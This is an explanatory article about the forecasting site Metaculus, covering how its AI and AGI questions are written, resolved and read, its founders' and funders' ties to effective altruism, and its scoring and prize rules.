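# Metaculus and its forecasts about artificial intelligence

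## What Metaculus is and how to read one of its forecasts

Metaculus is a public website, opened in 2015, where volunteers give probabilities and dates for future events and are scored when the answers are known. The company that runs it is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that commits a firm to a public purpose as well as to its owners. The site's questions cover elections, wars, epidemics, the economy and science as well as artificial intelligence. For each question, the site displays a single pooled estimate called the community prediction, which is roughly the middle of users' current forecasts, with more weight on newer ones. When people write that "Metaculus" expects something by a certain year, they usually mean this number.

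By its own count in July 2026, Metaculus had collected more than 4.03 million predictions on over 24,600 questions and had resolved more than 11,900 of them. That is an average of about 160 predictions per question, but participation varies widely. On one list of questions about advanced AI, Metaculus showed about 1,900 forecasters for the most popular question and 14 for the least popular.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, rather than only one, such as playing chess or translating. People who agree on this definition can still disagree about whether a particular system meets it. Someone must eventually judge a forecast right or wrong, so a forecast about AGI needs a stricter test with a result that anyone can check.

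### From proposal to resolution

Metaculus staff launch many of the questions, but any logged-in user can propose one, according to the site's FAQ. Elected volunteers called Community Moderators review the proposals. According to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, they typically take a week or two and send back drafts that need more work, with comments.

Most of the guidelines concern the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how and when Metaculus settles a question. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for proposals on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts "Will Congress do a good job?", which is too vague, with a usable question: whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026, preferably according to a named poll. Metaculus expresses the same requirement as a thought experiment, the Clairvoyance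 Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock: if a genuine clairvoyant read the question, could they tell you definitively whether the event happened? Metaculus expects some questions to struggle with this test, such as whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. A clairvoyant could not answer that because nobody has said how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. Metaculus recommends asking several narrower questions with checkable answers instead.

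Operationalization means replacing a vague notion with checkable tests, and some of the notion's meaning is usually lost. For example, a Congress with 41% approval isn't necessarily a good Congress. To limit this loss, Metaculus has a checklist item saying that a question's headline should claim neither more nor less than its criteria do, though it concedes that this is more an art than a science. Anyone who quotes a headline without reading the criteria is trusting that the two match.

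The rest of the sequence is easiest to follow with a real question. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, released a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles are meant to be fairly easy for people and hard for AI. At least two people had solved each one in under two attempts. The foundation started a contest on the puzzles at the same time, and Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) was about the top score on the contest's public leaderboard on 31 August.

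That question opened on 26 May 2025. Before a question opens, it has the status "upcoming" and its wording can still change. Afterwards Metaculus strongly discourages changes, since they could alter the meaning of existing forecasts. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. Forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like while the question is open. They can also withdraw, which removes their forecast from the pool from then on but keeps it in the history.

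The answer to the leaderboard question depended on the standings on 31 August. Forecasting closed on 1 August, so nobody could wait to see the final standings before forecasting. When forecasting closed, 124 people had made forecasts. Metaculus resolved the question on 1 September.

Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, except for a few unusually important ones, whose criteria name an outside person or group, called a Resolution Council, to do it. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract, and administrators give them priority over the background notes on the same page. Administrators have limited time, and the guidelines say that Metaculus will reject a question that needs more than about fifteen minutes of their work, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. This presumably favours questions about numbers that are already published, such as leaderboards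 and official statistics.

Some questions never get an answer. If the facts remain unclear, because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared, the administrators resolve the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the criteria didn't cover what happened, or the question rested on a false assumption, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. The distinction dates from April 2023. Before then, they resolved all such questions as ambiguous, including one about whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, but its author didn't know. Because the facts were clear, it looks like a question that would be annulled under the present rules.

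Long-range questions about AI are more exposed to this than most, because there is more time for things to happen that the question's writer did not foresee. A forecaster who works on such a question for years may end up with no score.

### What a forecaster enters

The simplest questions have a yes or no answer, and forecasters move a slider to set a probability. For example, one question was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. It resolved as no. This was easy to check because the question was about a company's public statement, but the result doesn't show what GPT-5 could do.

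When a question asks for a number or a date, the forecaster enters a probability distribution rather than a single probability. This is a curve that is high over the values they think likely and low over the rest. Metaculus supplies bell-shaped curves (logistic distributions) that the forecaster can shift and stretch with sliders. They can combine up to five of these curves and give each a weight.

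Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that a contest carries on as before and a 30% chance that a much stronger entry turns up. They give the curve for the first case a weight of 0.7 and the curve for the second a weight of 0.3. If the first curve has 90% of its probability below a score of 30, and the second only 20%, the combined chance of a score below 30 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A single bell curve could not easily express a belief with two humps like this.

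The question writer decides whether the ends of the range are closed or open. Closed ends suit a vote share, which must be between 0% and 100%. An open end lets forecasters put some probability beyond it without saying where. On the ARC Prize leaderboard question, the upper end was 30, and the pooled forecast had 8.7% of its probability above that.

Open ends matter a lot on date questions. When only six people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, which concerned an earlier ARC benchmark, the pooled forecast was February 2026, with 2.2% of the probability after January 2030. A forecaster who believed that no system would ever reach 85% had to put that probability past the upper edge, as did one who believed it would take until 2040.

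### One forecast, read in full

Metaculus lists its questions with a line of figures under each. In a copy of the list dated 26 October 2026, the figures under "What will be the highest score achieved on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027?" are 96.5 (94.4 to 98.3) and 755 forecasters.

The 96.5 is a benchmark score in percent, not a probability. The same list also has yes/no questions, whose figures look similar but are probabilities. For example, the 87% entry is the forecast chance that the group responsible for the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation. On the ARC-AGI-2 question, 96.5 is the median of the pooled distribution, which means the community prediction gives even odds that the year's best score will fall above or below it. The median is not necessarily the most likely single value.

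The question is about a maximum, so the answer can't be lower than the best score already on record. A high median late in the year can therefore reflect known results as much as foresight about the coming months. The same question would have been a much harder test of forecasting in January.

The two figures in brackets are the ends of the interquartile range. Half of the probability lies between 94.4 and 98.3, with a quarter below and a quarter above. This range is much narrower than the span of reasonable outcomes, though readers used to the 95% intervals in scientific papers tend to mistake it for that. If the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often things happen, the true answer should fall outside the range half the time, so an outcome of 93 would not mean the forecast was bad.

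The range also doesn't measure how far the forecasters disagree. A wide range can come from forecasters who are each very unsure or who are each quite sure of different things, and the three displayed figures don't show which. The distribution is also lopsided. Scores stop at 100, so the top quarter of the probability covers less than two points, while the bottom quarter has far more room to spread out.

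On a date question, the median is a date, and part of the forecast can fall in the past. The same copy of the list has a question on when, if ever, a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" will be launched. Its median is 19 February 2028, and its interquartile range runs from 10 July 2026 to July 2033. The lower end had already passed, so a quarter of the probability was on past dates. This need not be an error. A date question resolves to the day the criteria were met, even if that only becomes clear later, so a forecaster may think the event has already happened before anyone has ruled on it. Or some of the 91 forecasters may not have returned to update their forecasts.

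That possibility also affects how to read the 755, which is the number of people who have forecast on the question. They are not a sample from any population, and the count doesn't show what they know about AI or when they last looked at the question. There is some reason to think that many of them first forecast early. Metaculus runs a yearly contest with Astral Codex Ten, and according to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the $10,000 in prizes depended on the forecasts in place on 17 January. Later changes counted only towards the site's own leaderboards. The ARC-AGI-2 question seems to have been part of the contest, since Manifold's *[ACX 2026] What percent of the top 5 human average score*, a page on another forecasting site, links to it under the contest's label. Longterm Wiki's copy of the list shows that the question already had 724 forecasters on 20 March 2026, 96% of the later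 total.

The median in that March copy was 91.4. It then rose by about five points while only 31 people joined. Some of the earlier forecasters must have raised their estimates, or the newcomers, whose more recent forecasts are weighted more heavily, pulled the median up. Probably both happened. The rise may therefore be due to far fewer than 755 people, so the total number of forecasters is a poor guide to how much recent thinking a forecast reflects.

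Finally, the forecast is only about a benchmark score. A score of 96.5 would mean that a system had solved nearly all of one set of puzzles. ARC Prize itself has a much more demanding idea of AGI, under which people can no longer find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Readers have to judge for themselves what the score would imply about general intelligence.

### Markets, surveys and chosen panels

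Metaculus collects forecasts from its users and pools them. News reports often call it a prediction market, but it isn't one, because traders in a prediction market stake money on outcomes. A share in such a market might pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Someone who thinks the chance is 75% buys shares, which raises the price by an amount that depends largely on how much they are willing to spend. On Metaculus, the same person enters 75% and the site pools it with the other forecasts. Users can't pay to give their forecasts more weight, and they don't lose money if they are wrong.

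Metaculus offers some prize money, such as the $5,000 pool for the autumn 2026 Metaculus Cup, but the reward for most forecasting on the site is a place on a leaderboard. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* compares the site's forecasters to Wikipedia editors, who work largely for the pleasure of contributing. That motive may not produce forecasts as careful as a financial stake would, especially when the answer is decades away. Prediction markets also have trouble with such distant questions, because a trader's money may be tied up until the question settles. Some markets, such as those on Manifold, use a play currency instead of real money, and some of Manifold's markets settle according to what Metaculus decides.

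In an expert survey, researchers choose a population, such as everyone who published at certain AI conferences, write to all of it or a sample, and report what the people who replied believed at that time. Each person typically answers once, and usually no one scores the answers later. Because the population is defined, readers know whom the answers are meant to represent, although the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Metaculus forecasters choose themselves, so their forecasts don't represent a defined population in this way. But they can publicly change their forecasts as often as they like, and the site keeps a record of how each of them has done.

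People also confuse the community prediction with the forecasts of a panel picked for accuracy. The best-known panel is the superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that Tetlock co-led, chose for their top results in its tournaments. Metaculus has its own panel, the Pro Forecasters, recruited mainly from users with the best track records, and offers their services to organisations that want forecasts with written reasoning. The pros may forecast on public questions too, but the figure under an ordinary question, such as the one on ARC-AGI-2, comes from anyone who signed up and entered a number. By default, the site leaves out bots, which are AI systems that forecast without a person choosing each number.

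## The founders, the funders and the rationalist and effective-altruist communities

Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, launched Metaculus in November 2015 with Max Wainwright, a data scientist. According to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, early visitors could forecast whether 2016 would be the hottest year on record, whether evidence of aliens would turn up soon, and whether people would be hailing self-driving taxis within a few years.

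Aguirre had a more serious purpose in mind for the site. In 2014 he had helped to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from new technology. In January 2016 FLI published *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016), his account of why he had started Metaculus. In it he complained about experts who dismiss a risk without putting a number on it. In his example, a scientist worries that runaway global warming could make Earth like Venus, and an expert replies that this isn't very likely. The scientist asks whether that means 0.0001%, 1% or 10%, and the expert just repeats the answer. That answer is almost no help to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing such a disaster, or how to rank it against nuclear war or an engineered virus.

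Aguirre's alternative was a "probability map" of possible futures. To estimate a small probability, he argued, forecasters should break the event into routes and each route into steps. One route to nuclear war might begin with protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia. Forecasters could estimate the chance of such protests within five years, then the chance that NATO would respond by sending more forces, the chance that ten or more demonstrators would die, and the chance that the violence would escalate into a military conflict if both happened. Suppose, for illustration, that they answered 20%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the reinforcements and the deaths are independent once protests begin, the chance of a conflict by this route is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.3%. Forecasters would then have to estimate the further steps to nuclear war and add up the many other routes. Aguirre expected the map to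 have serious errors and large blank areas, but he thought it would still be much better than no map.

Aguirre needed a crowd to draw his map and a way to find out who in the crowd was good at forecasting. Wikipedia gave him hope about the crowd. To show that good forecasters could be identified, he pointed to Aggregative Contingent Estimation, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Good Judgment Project was part of that programme, and Aguirre took its results as evidence that forecasting is a lasting skill that people can learn. The AGI forecasts that later made Metaculus well known are not much like his map, because each gives a single date, with no chain of nearer events that forecasters could check along the way.

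SciCast, another site for forecasting science and technology, was closing at about the same time. George Mason University had launched it in January 2014 with IARPA money. After losing its main IARPA funding, SciCast's team took leave of its users in June 2015, hoping to reopen that autumn with a new sponsor, but the site had not reopened by January 2016. There is no sign that Metaculus took over SciCast's software or users, and Aguirre's essay doesn't mention SciCast among its precedents, though the timing and subject matter make Metaculus look like a successor. The link is more like a shared background, since SciCast grew out of a project that had competed in the same IARPA programme as the Good Judgment Project.

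Aguirre was thinking about AI from early on. In *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, a profile for the magazine Inverse, Ronson describes him as worried that AI could cause an apocalypse and puzzled that other people weren't worried. Aguirre blamed a lack of credible predictions, because people don't prepare for something if they can't tell whether it is plausible.

Many people in two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, shared this worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the habit of putting numbers on it. The rationalist community grew up around blogs and forums such as LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, whose readers try to reason more accurately, often by attaching probabilities to their beliefs. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Aguirre's essay mentions effective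 altruists among those who could use calibrated probabilities, since they weigh how good or bad an outcome would be by how likely it is.

People often describe Metaculus as close to these communities, which could mean that it shares leaders, money, users or events with them. Each of these links needs its own evidence, because a site could take a foundation's money and still have users who have never heard of the foundation.

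### Leaders and corporate form

The clearest personal tie is Aguirre, who is now FLI's executive director. FLI funded technical research on AI safety as early as 2015, and in early 2023 it issued an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Aguirre told Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that FLI still wanted a pause on developing AGI, and he counted Metaculus among his current roles. So one of the people behind the best-known forecasts of when AGI will arrive also leads a group that campaigns on AGI. This is a potential conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that he has acted on it. He also said that he started Metaculus partly to be of service to FLI, but that it has been "surprisingly little" use there.

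The company's chief executives have had more varied backgrounds. Gaia Dempsey had been an adviser to Metaculus and then the driving force behind its pandemic project before it chose her as chief executive. When Aguirre announced her appointment, he said that he would stay on as president of the board and that the other founders would remain closely involved.

Metaculus became a public benefit corporation under Dempsey in September 2022, at about the time it passed one million predictions. Its aims under the new charter were to develop the forecasting community and forecasting research, to inform the decisions of organisations that serve the public good, and to give the public more access to forecasts. The company must report every year on its progress towards these aims. Dempsey (2022) said in the same announcement that Metaculus was building a team for AI forecasting, which had been one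 subject among many on the site. She had promoted one of its machine learning engineers, Lawrence Phillips, to lead the team and was advertising three more jobs on it.

Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024 and still held the post in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026) launched a new benchmark of AI forecasting. He came from AI safety, broadly understood. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*, he was previously president of the AI Objectives Institute, where he developed a tool to help under-resourced communities communicate with the officials who serve them. Before that, he founded a company that forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as a mentor in *Vehbi Deger Turan (Deger)*.

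The institute that Turan led doesn't share FLI's position on a pause. According to a summary by the IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, the institute aimed to steer AI's objectives and not "to restrain AI's progress". People who work on AI safety disagree about many things, including how soon AGI will arrive, so a chief executive's background in the field doesn't indicate what date he would like the site to show.

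### Money

Metaculus's first substantial grants came from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), a report on the fund's grants in those months, lists two to Metaculus, totalling $308,043. The larger, of $234,543, paid for staff time to run about ten tournaments on topics such as biosecurity, animal welfare and AI, to improve the site's tools, and to survey the forecasts' effects. The smaller, of $73,500, paid for an "EA Question Author" for a year and put $20,000 towards prizes. The author's likely tasks included writing questions of interest to effective altruists and helping to choose the tournaments' topics.

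The same report illustrates how closely connected these communities were. Michael Aird, the fund manager who evaluated both grants, was working with Metaculus on a tournament of his own at the time. He disclosed this, gathered the information for his colleagues and did not vote. Another EA fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, had already made two smaller grants to Metaculus.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close links to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving, later gave Metaculus much larger sums. It listed five awards. Most of the dates below come from its page *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024) and from *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022), a page by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of the money.

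| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $100,000 | Forecasts about the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | The forecasting platform and services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | The forecasting platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | The forecasting platform |
| By November 2025 | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

The five awards total $11,882,400, and the three for the platform make up about 95% of that. Open Philanthropy said it made the largest award because it expected better planning tools for itself, its grantees and many others in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. The last award came from its AI risk programme.

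According to secondary accounts, Metaculus also received $20,000 in October 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt the following month. This brings the total of the grants of known size to about $12.2 million, about 97% of which came from Open Philanthropy.

That 97% is a share of grants, not of income. Metaculus also runs contests and provides forecasts for organisations, and the funders' pages don't give its total revenue, so these figures don't show how much of its budget came from Open Philanthropy. Metaculus had about 25 employees in 2023, so that year's $3 million would come to about $120,000 per employee if the company spent it within twelve months, though it may have spread the money over longer. Even so, Metaculus probably couldn't have kept a staff of that size without these grants or similar funding.

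Apart from any bias, this sort of dependence carries the risk that the funding will end, as SciCast's closure had shown. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, and it gives the Navigating Transformative AI fund as an example. Grantmakers who specialise in AI may well decide whether Metaculus gets more money from Coefficient Giving. They would have reason to favour the site's AI questions over those on other subjects, such as elections, although Metaculus could look for other funders for those.

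### Users and the Astral Codex Ten contest

Metaculus's most regular event with the rationalist community is a yearly prediction contest with Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Metaculus will host its fifth of these contests in 2027. Many of the entrants are Alexander's readers, who also supply some of the questions. For 2027, Astral Codex Ten offers the usual $10,000 for the best forecasters and another $3,000 for the ten people whose suggestions contribute most.

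Different parties seem to have had the final say over the questions in different years. Metaculus advertised the 2025 set as "curated by Scott Alexander". For 2027, the readers suggest questions, and Metaculus plans to select about 35.

The contest matters for the AI forecasts because it can supply most of a question's forecasters, as it may have done for the question on the best ARC-AGI-2 score of 2026. Some of them must have been regular users who would have answered anyway. But a question that reaches a blog's readers in January will attract a different group from one that only regular users see.

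Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* gives the results for 2025. Peter Wildeford, a leader at two EA organisations, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, won from a field of 2,975 participants. Rethink Priorities had earlier been Metaculus's partner in a tournament on nuclear risk. These ties fit the picture of a close-knit community, but one winner is weak evidence about the entrants as a whole. Alexander did not know the people who came second to fifth, and he invited them to write to him if they wanted a profile.

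Metaculus reported that between January 2023 and August 2025 users donated $21,966.07 of their prize money to funds and organisations aligned with effective altruism. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had once given grants to Metaculus, was first on the list of the ten charities that received the most. Clearly some successful forecasters are sympathetic to the movement, but it is less clear how many, because the figure leaves out everyone who kept their prize, and a few big winners could account for much of the total.

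Metaculus also recruits on the communities' forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, where its staff announce new features and tournaments. The EA Forum's topic page on Metaculus shows a steady run of these posts. Some attract little interest. A July 2024 announcement about Metaculus's software had 44 points from readers' votes and no comments when LessWrong's *Metaculus* page listed it. The number of visitors arriving from the two forums would be better evidence, but no such figures seem to be public.

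Metaculus has looked for users well beyond these circles. Early in 2025 it ran a contest with Bridgewater Associates, an asset management firm, for the second year. The contest offered $25,000 in prizes, a separate leaderboard for undergraduates, and a chance of work at the firm for those who did well. By one account more than 17,000 people took part, nearly six times as many as in that year's Astral Codex Ten contest. With that many participants, it is hard to describe Metaculus's users simply as rationalists and effective altruists. But most entrants probably didn't stay to forecast AGI, and a contest that doubles as recruitment for a finance firm presumably attracts people with other interests. The site's total membership is a poor guide to who forecasts on its AI questions.

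### What the ties could affect

Funders have had a say in which questions the site asks. The EA Question Author is the clearest example, since effective altruists paid for someone to write questions they wanted answered. In autumn 2022, Metaculus also ran a tournament on statistics from the website Our World in Data, with forecasts reaching as far as 2122, and chose the statistics together with the project's funders. None of this was secret or improper. Organisations often commission research on topics they care about, and partners with no connection to effective altruism do the same on Metaculus. For example, Bright Line Watch, a nonpartisan group that monitors threats to American democracy, designed an index of those threats that Metaculus hosts.

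This influence probably had some limits, since grants for particular topics or tournaments, including both from the EA Infrastructure Fund, come to a little under $1 million of the $12.2 million. The rest was for the platform in general. A company hoping for another platform grant might still choose questions with the funder in mind, without being asked, but this would be difficult to tell apart from the founders' own interests. Aguirre was worried about AI catastrophe before Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus any money, and he might have wanted the same questions on the site without it.

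Aguirre thinks most of the value of forecasting lies in working out exactly what to ask. He told Filan that once someone has defined an event carefully, it hardly ever matters whether its probability is 70% or 80%, because few decisions depend on the difference. If he is right, the ties are strongest at the stage that matters most, choosing the questions. A site with dozens of questions about AGI and few about, say, ordinary software failures in hospitals will influence which AI problems its readers think are worth attention, even if every forecast is honest and well calibrated.

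He made an exception for AGI itself, saying that whether the Metaculus date is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about. That gives people in the field a reason to care about the date, but they can't move it directly with money, because users can't buy extra weight for their forecasts. A funder that wanted an earlier date would have to persuade forecasters or bring in new ones. It would also be distorting its own information, since Open Philanthropy said it wanted the forecasts for its own planning and that of its grantees.

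The ties could still affect the forecasts indirectly, by influencing who takes part. People who learned about AI from the same forums may share assumptions about how fast it will progress, and the pooled forecast would then reflect those assumptions even if nobody interfered. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast worse. Aguirre argues that people in AI take the AGI forecasts seriously because well-informed users make them and think carefully about the technical details. A sceptic would answer that a crowd corrects mistakes best when its members don't all make the same ones. Both could be true, since a group may know more than outsiders about the technology and still share mistaken assumptions about how long it takes to put it to use.

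Resolution is harder to influence. The criteria are public for months or years before administrators settle a question, and everyone who forecast on it has a score at stake and can complain in the comments. Administrators have almost no room to favour anybody on a question about a published figure. They have more when they consider annulling a question or when the criteria depend on judgement, as they may if someone has to decide whether an AI system counts as "general". This discretion is a worry because the administrators work for a company whose largest known donor cares a great deal about AI. Having an outside Resolution Council decide the most important questions would remove much of this worry.

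The three aims in the 2022 charter do not include independence from funders, and the second, to inform organisations that serve the public good, easily covers work for a donor such as Open Philanthropy. More practical help came in 2024, when Metaculus rewrote its software and published the code under a licence that lets anyone read, reuse and change it. Outsiders can now check the arithmetic that turns forecasts into scores and into a community prediction. People still have to judge what to ask and how a disputed question should resolve.

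## How forecasters are scored

Metaculus scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened. Using that probability itself as the score would be the simplest method, but it would reward exaggeration. A forecast of 80% would score 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't. Someone who believed the event was 80% likely would therefore expect a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, by saying 80%, and 0.8 by saying 100%.

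Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus uses one called the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If someone believes that an event has probability q and enters p, they expect a score of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Raising p slightly increases the first term at a rate of q/p and decreases the second at a rate of (1 − q)/(1 − p). The first rate is larger when p is below q and smaller when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q.

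Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by about 0.009 if they are right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong. A forecast of 0% for something that happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus chose this rule over the Brier score, a proper rule that uses squared errors, because it wanted scores to be more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%.

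### Baseline and peer scores

Logarithmic scores on yes/no questions are always negative, which users found unintuitive. The baseline score rescales them so that zero is what a forecaster would get by giving every outcome the same chance. For a yes/no question, the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* comes to 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% gets 0, and certainty in the right answer would get 100. Here is what someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance can expect from four different forecasts:

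| Forecast | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score if the event happens | +48 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Score if it doesn't | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average to expect | +24 | +28 | +21 | −34 |

The 99% forecast scores highest of the four if the event happens, although it is the worst choice on average. So you can't learn much about a forecaster from one question.

The baseline score is also an unfair way to compare people who chose different questions, because anyone can do well on easy ones. The peer score corrects for this by comparing forecasters on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and each of the others'. Suppose one person gives an event an 80% chance, two others give it 60% and 50%, and it happens. The differences are ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.288, and ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.470. Their average is 0.379, so the first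 person's peer score is about +38. The others get about −5 and −33, and the three scores add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. If the event hadn't happened, the first person would have scored about −80.

Questions about dates and numbers need a different method because the probability of any exact value is zero. Metaculus uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true answer, on a scale where a flat curve over the whole range has a height of 1. If both ends of the range are closed, the baseline score is 50 times the natural logarithm of that height. A height of 3 scores about +55, and a height of 0.5 scores about −35. If the answer falls outside the range, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to values beyond that end, as on a yes/no question.

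The rest of the curve has no effect, so a near miss gets no separate credit. If AGI arrived in 2033, someone who had been certain of 2031 could score as badly as someone who had been certain of 2060. Metaculus asked its users about scores that take the whole curve into account. They were fairly evenly split, and Metaculus kept the existing method.

### Scores over time

Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period between a question's opening and its scheduled closing date. In its example, a question is open for five days and resolves as yes. A user enters nothing on the first day, 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The 70% stands for two days, so the daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, and the average is +27. This method rewards people for starting early and keeping their forecasts current. Metaculus acknowledges that it also penalises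 people with good judgement who don't have time to update their forecasts.

Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a user had an active forecast. For example, a user with an active forecast for 80 days of a 100-day question has 80% coverage. A spot score is based only on the forecast active at one moment, usually when Metaculus first reveals the community prediction.

If a question resolves early, the remaining days until the scheduled closing date count as zeros in the average. This surprises people who were right and got a small score, but it removes an incentive to exaggerate the chance of early resolution. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast of being fired by the end of the year is 24% this week and 5%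 afterwards. If the score were an average over only the days before resolution, Alex would expect +36 from honest forecasts and +68 from saying 99% in the first week, because only that week's forecast would count if the firing came early. With the zeros included, Alex expects +56 from honest forecasts and +48 from saying 99% in the first week.

### The old points system

According to Metaculus, the site's main score until November 2023 was Metaculus points. These combined a comparison with 50%, like today's baseline score, and a bet against the other forecasters. Both parts counted for more when more people forecast on a question, but the bet's weight grew faster. On a yes/no question with 30 forecasters, the first part was multiplied by 60 and the bet by 30. With 210 forecasters, both were multiplied by 90.

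Points were a proper score, so forecasters had no reason to misstate their probabilities, but they did have a reason to answer as many questions as possible. On a question with 30 forecasters and a well-calibrated community prediction of 80%, a user who copied that prediction would earn about 17 points on average from the first part of the score alone.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described the resulting dispute in March 2021. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had considered using Metaculus forecasts in his weekly coronavirus roundup, but the scoring rule discouraged him. On some questions, users gained points even if their forecasts were as wrong as possible. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour on one.

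Aguirre (2021) explained the system in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* and acknowledged its shortcomings. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of his defence, the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions, and accurate forecasters still earned far more than careless ones. The best strategy for a lazy user was to copy the existing forecast, which would leave that forecast unchanged.

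Sempere and Lawsen (2021) argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that people who copy the crowd to collect points rarely come back to update, so their old forecasts hold the pooled forecast in place when news should move it. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within months just by copying. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction.

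The scores that Metaculus introduced in November 2023 separated the two things that points had mixed. The baseline score still rewards volume, because Metaculus wanted a number that users could reliably increase with effort. The peer score, an idea that Metaculus credits to Sempere, replaced an earlier comparison with the community median. Under an earlier tournament rule, someone who said 80% when the median was 40% got ln(80/40), or 0.69, if the event happened. The median is very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, which many found demoralising, whereas peer scores average zero.

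Forecasters can still score well under the new system by copying the community prediction. It is better than most individual forecasts, so it usually gets a positive peer score, and so does anyone who copies it. Metaculus' main defence against copying is to hide the community prediction when a question first opens.

### Prizes and medals

A contest that pays only the top few places gives forecasters who want the money a reason to aim for a high rank rather than for accuracy. An honest forecast tends to resemble those of other well-informed people, so a forecaster trying to finish ahead of them can benefit from overstating the chance of an unlikely outcome.

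Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions with prizes for the top three. One player knew the true probabilities and competed against 30 others who made errors. When this player forecast honestly, they finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much above the roughly 10% expected by chance. Misreporting one question could raise this to 16.2%, and misreporting two could raise it to 17.3%. In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, the players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, behind even the unskilled ones. The advantage of distorting a forecast fell sharply in longer tournaments.

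Prizes can also discourage people from sharing useful information. A $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress attracted few forecasts in its first round, and the organisers then required at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had come to comment less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because it was better for them not to share. Prizes may not be the only reason, since the unpaid parts of the site also have a leaderboard and some people don't like writing comments.

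In March 2024, Metaculus adopted a rule that spreads prize money more smoothly. According to its *Scores FAQ*, Metaculus adds up each user's peer scores over the tournament, weighting some questions more than others, and divides the prize pool in proportion to the squares of the totals. Users with negative totals get nothing. If only two users had positive totals, of 200 and 100, they would receive 80% and 20% of the money.

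Squaring total scores gives forecasters a small incentive to gamble. The expected square of a total is the square of its average plus its variance, so a riskier forecast can be worth more even if it slightly lowers the average. As the number of independent questions grows, the squared average grows with the square of that number, while the variance grows only in proportion to it, so skill gradually matters more than luck. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. In 2024 it conceded that people with totals near zero might gain a little by exaggerating, since a negative total is no worse for them than zero.

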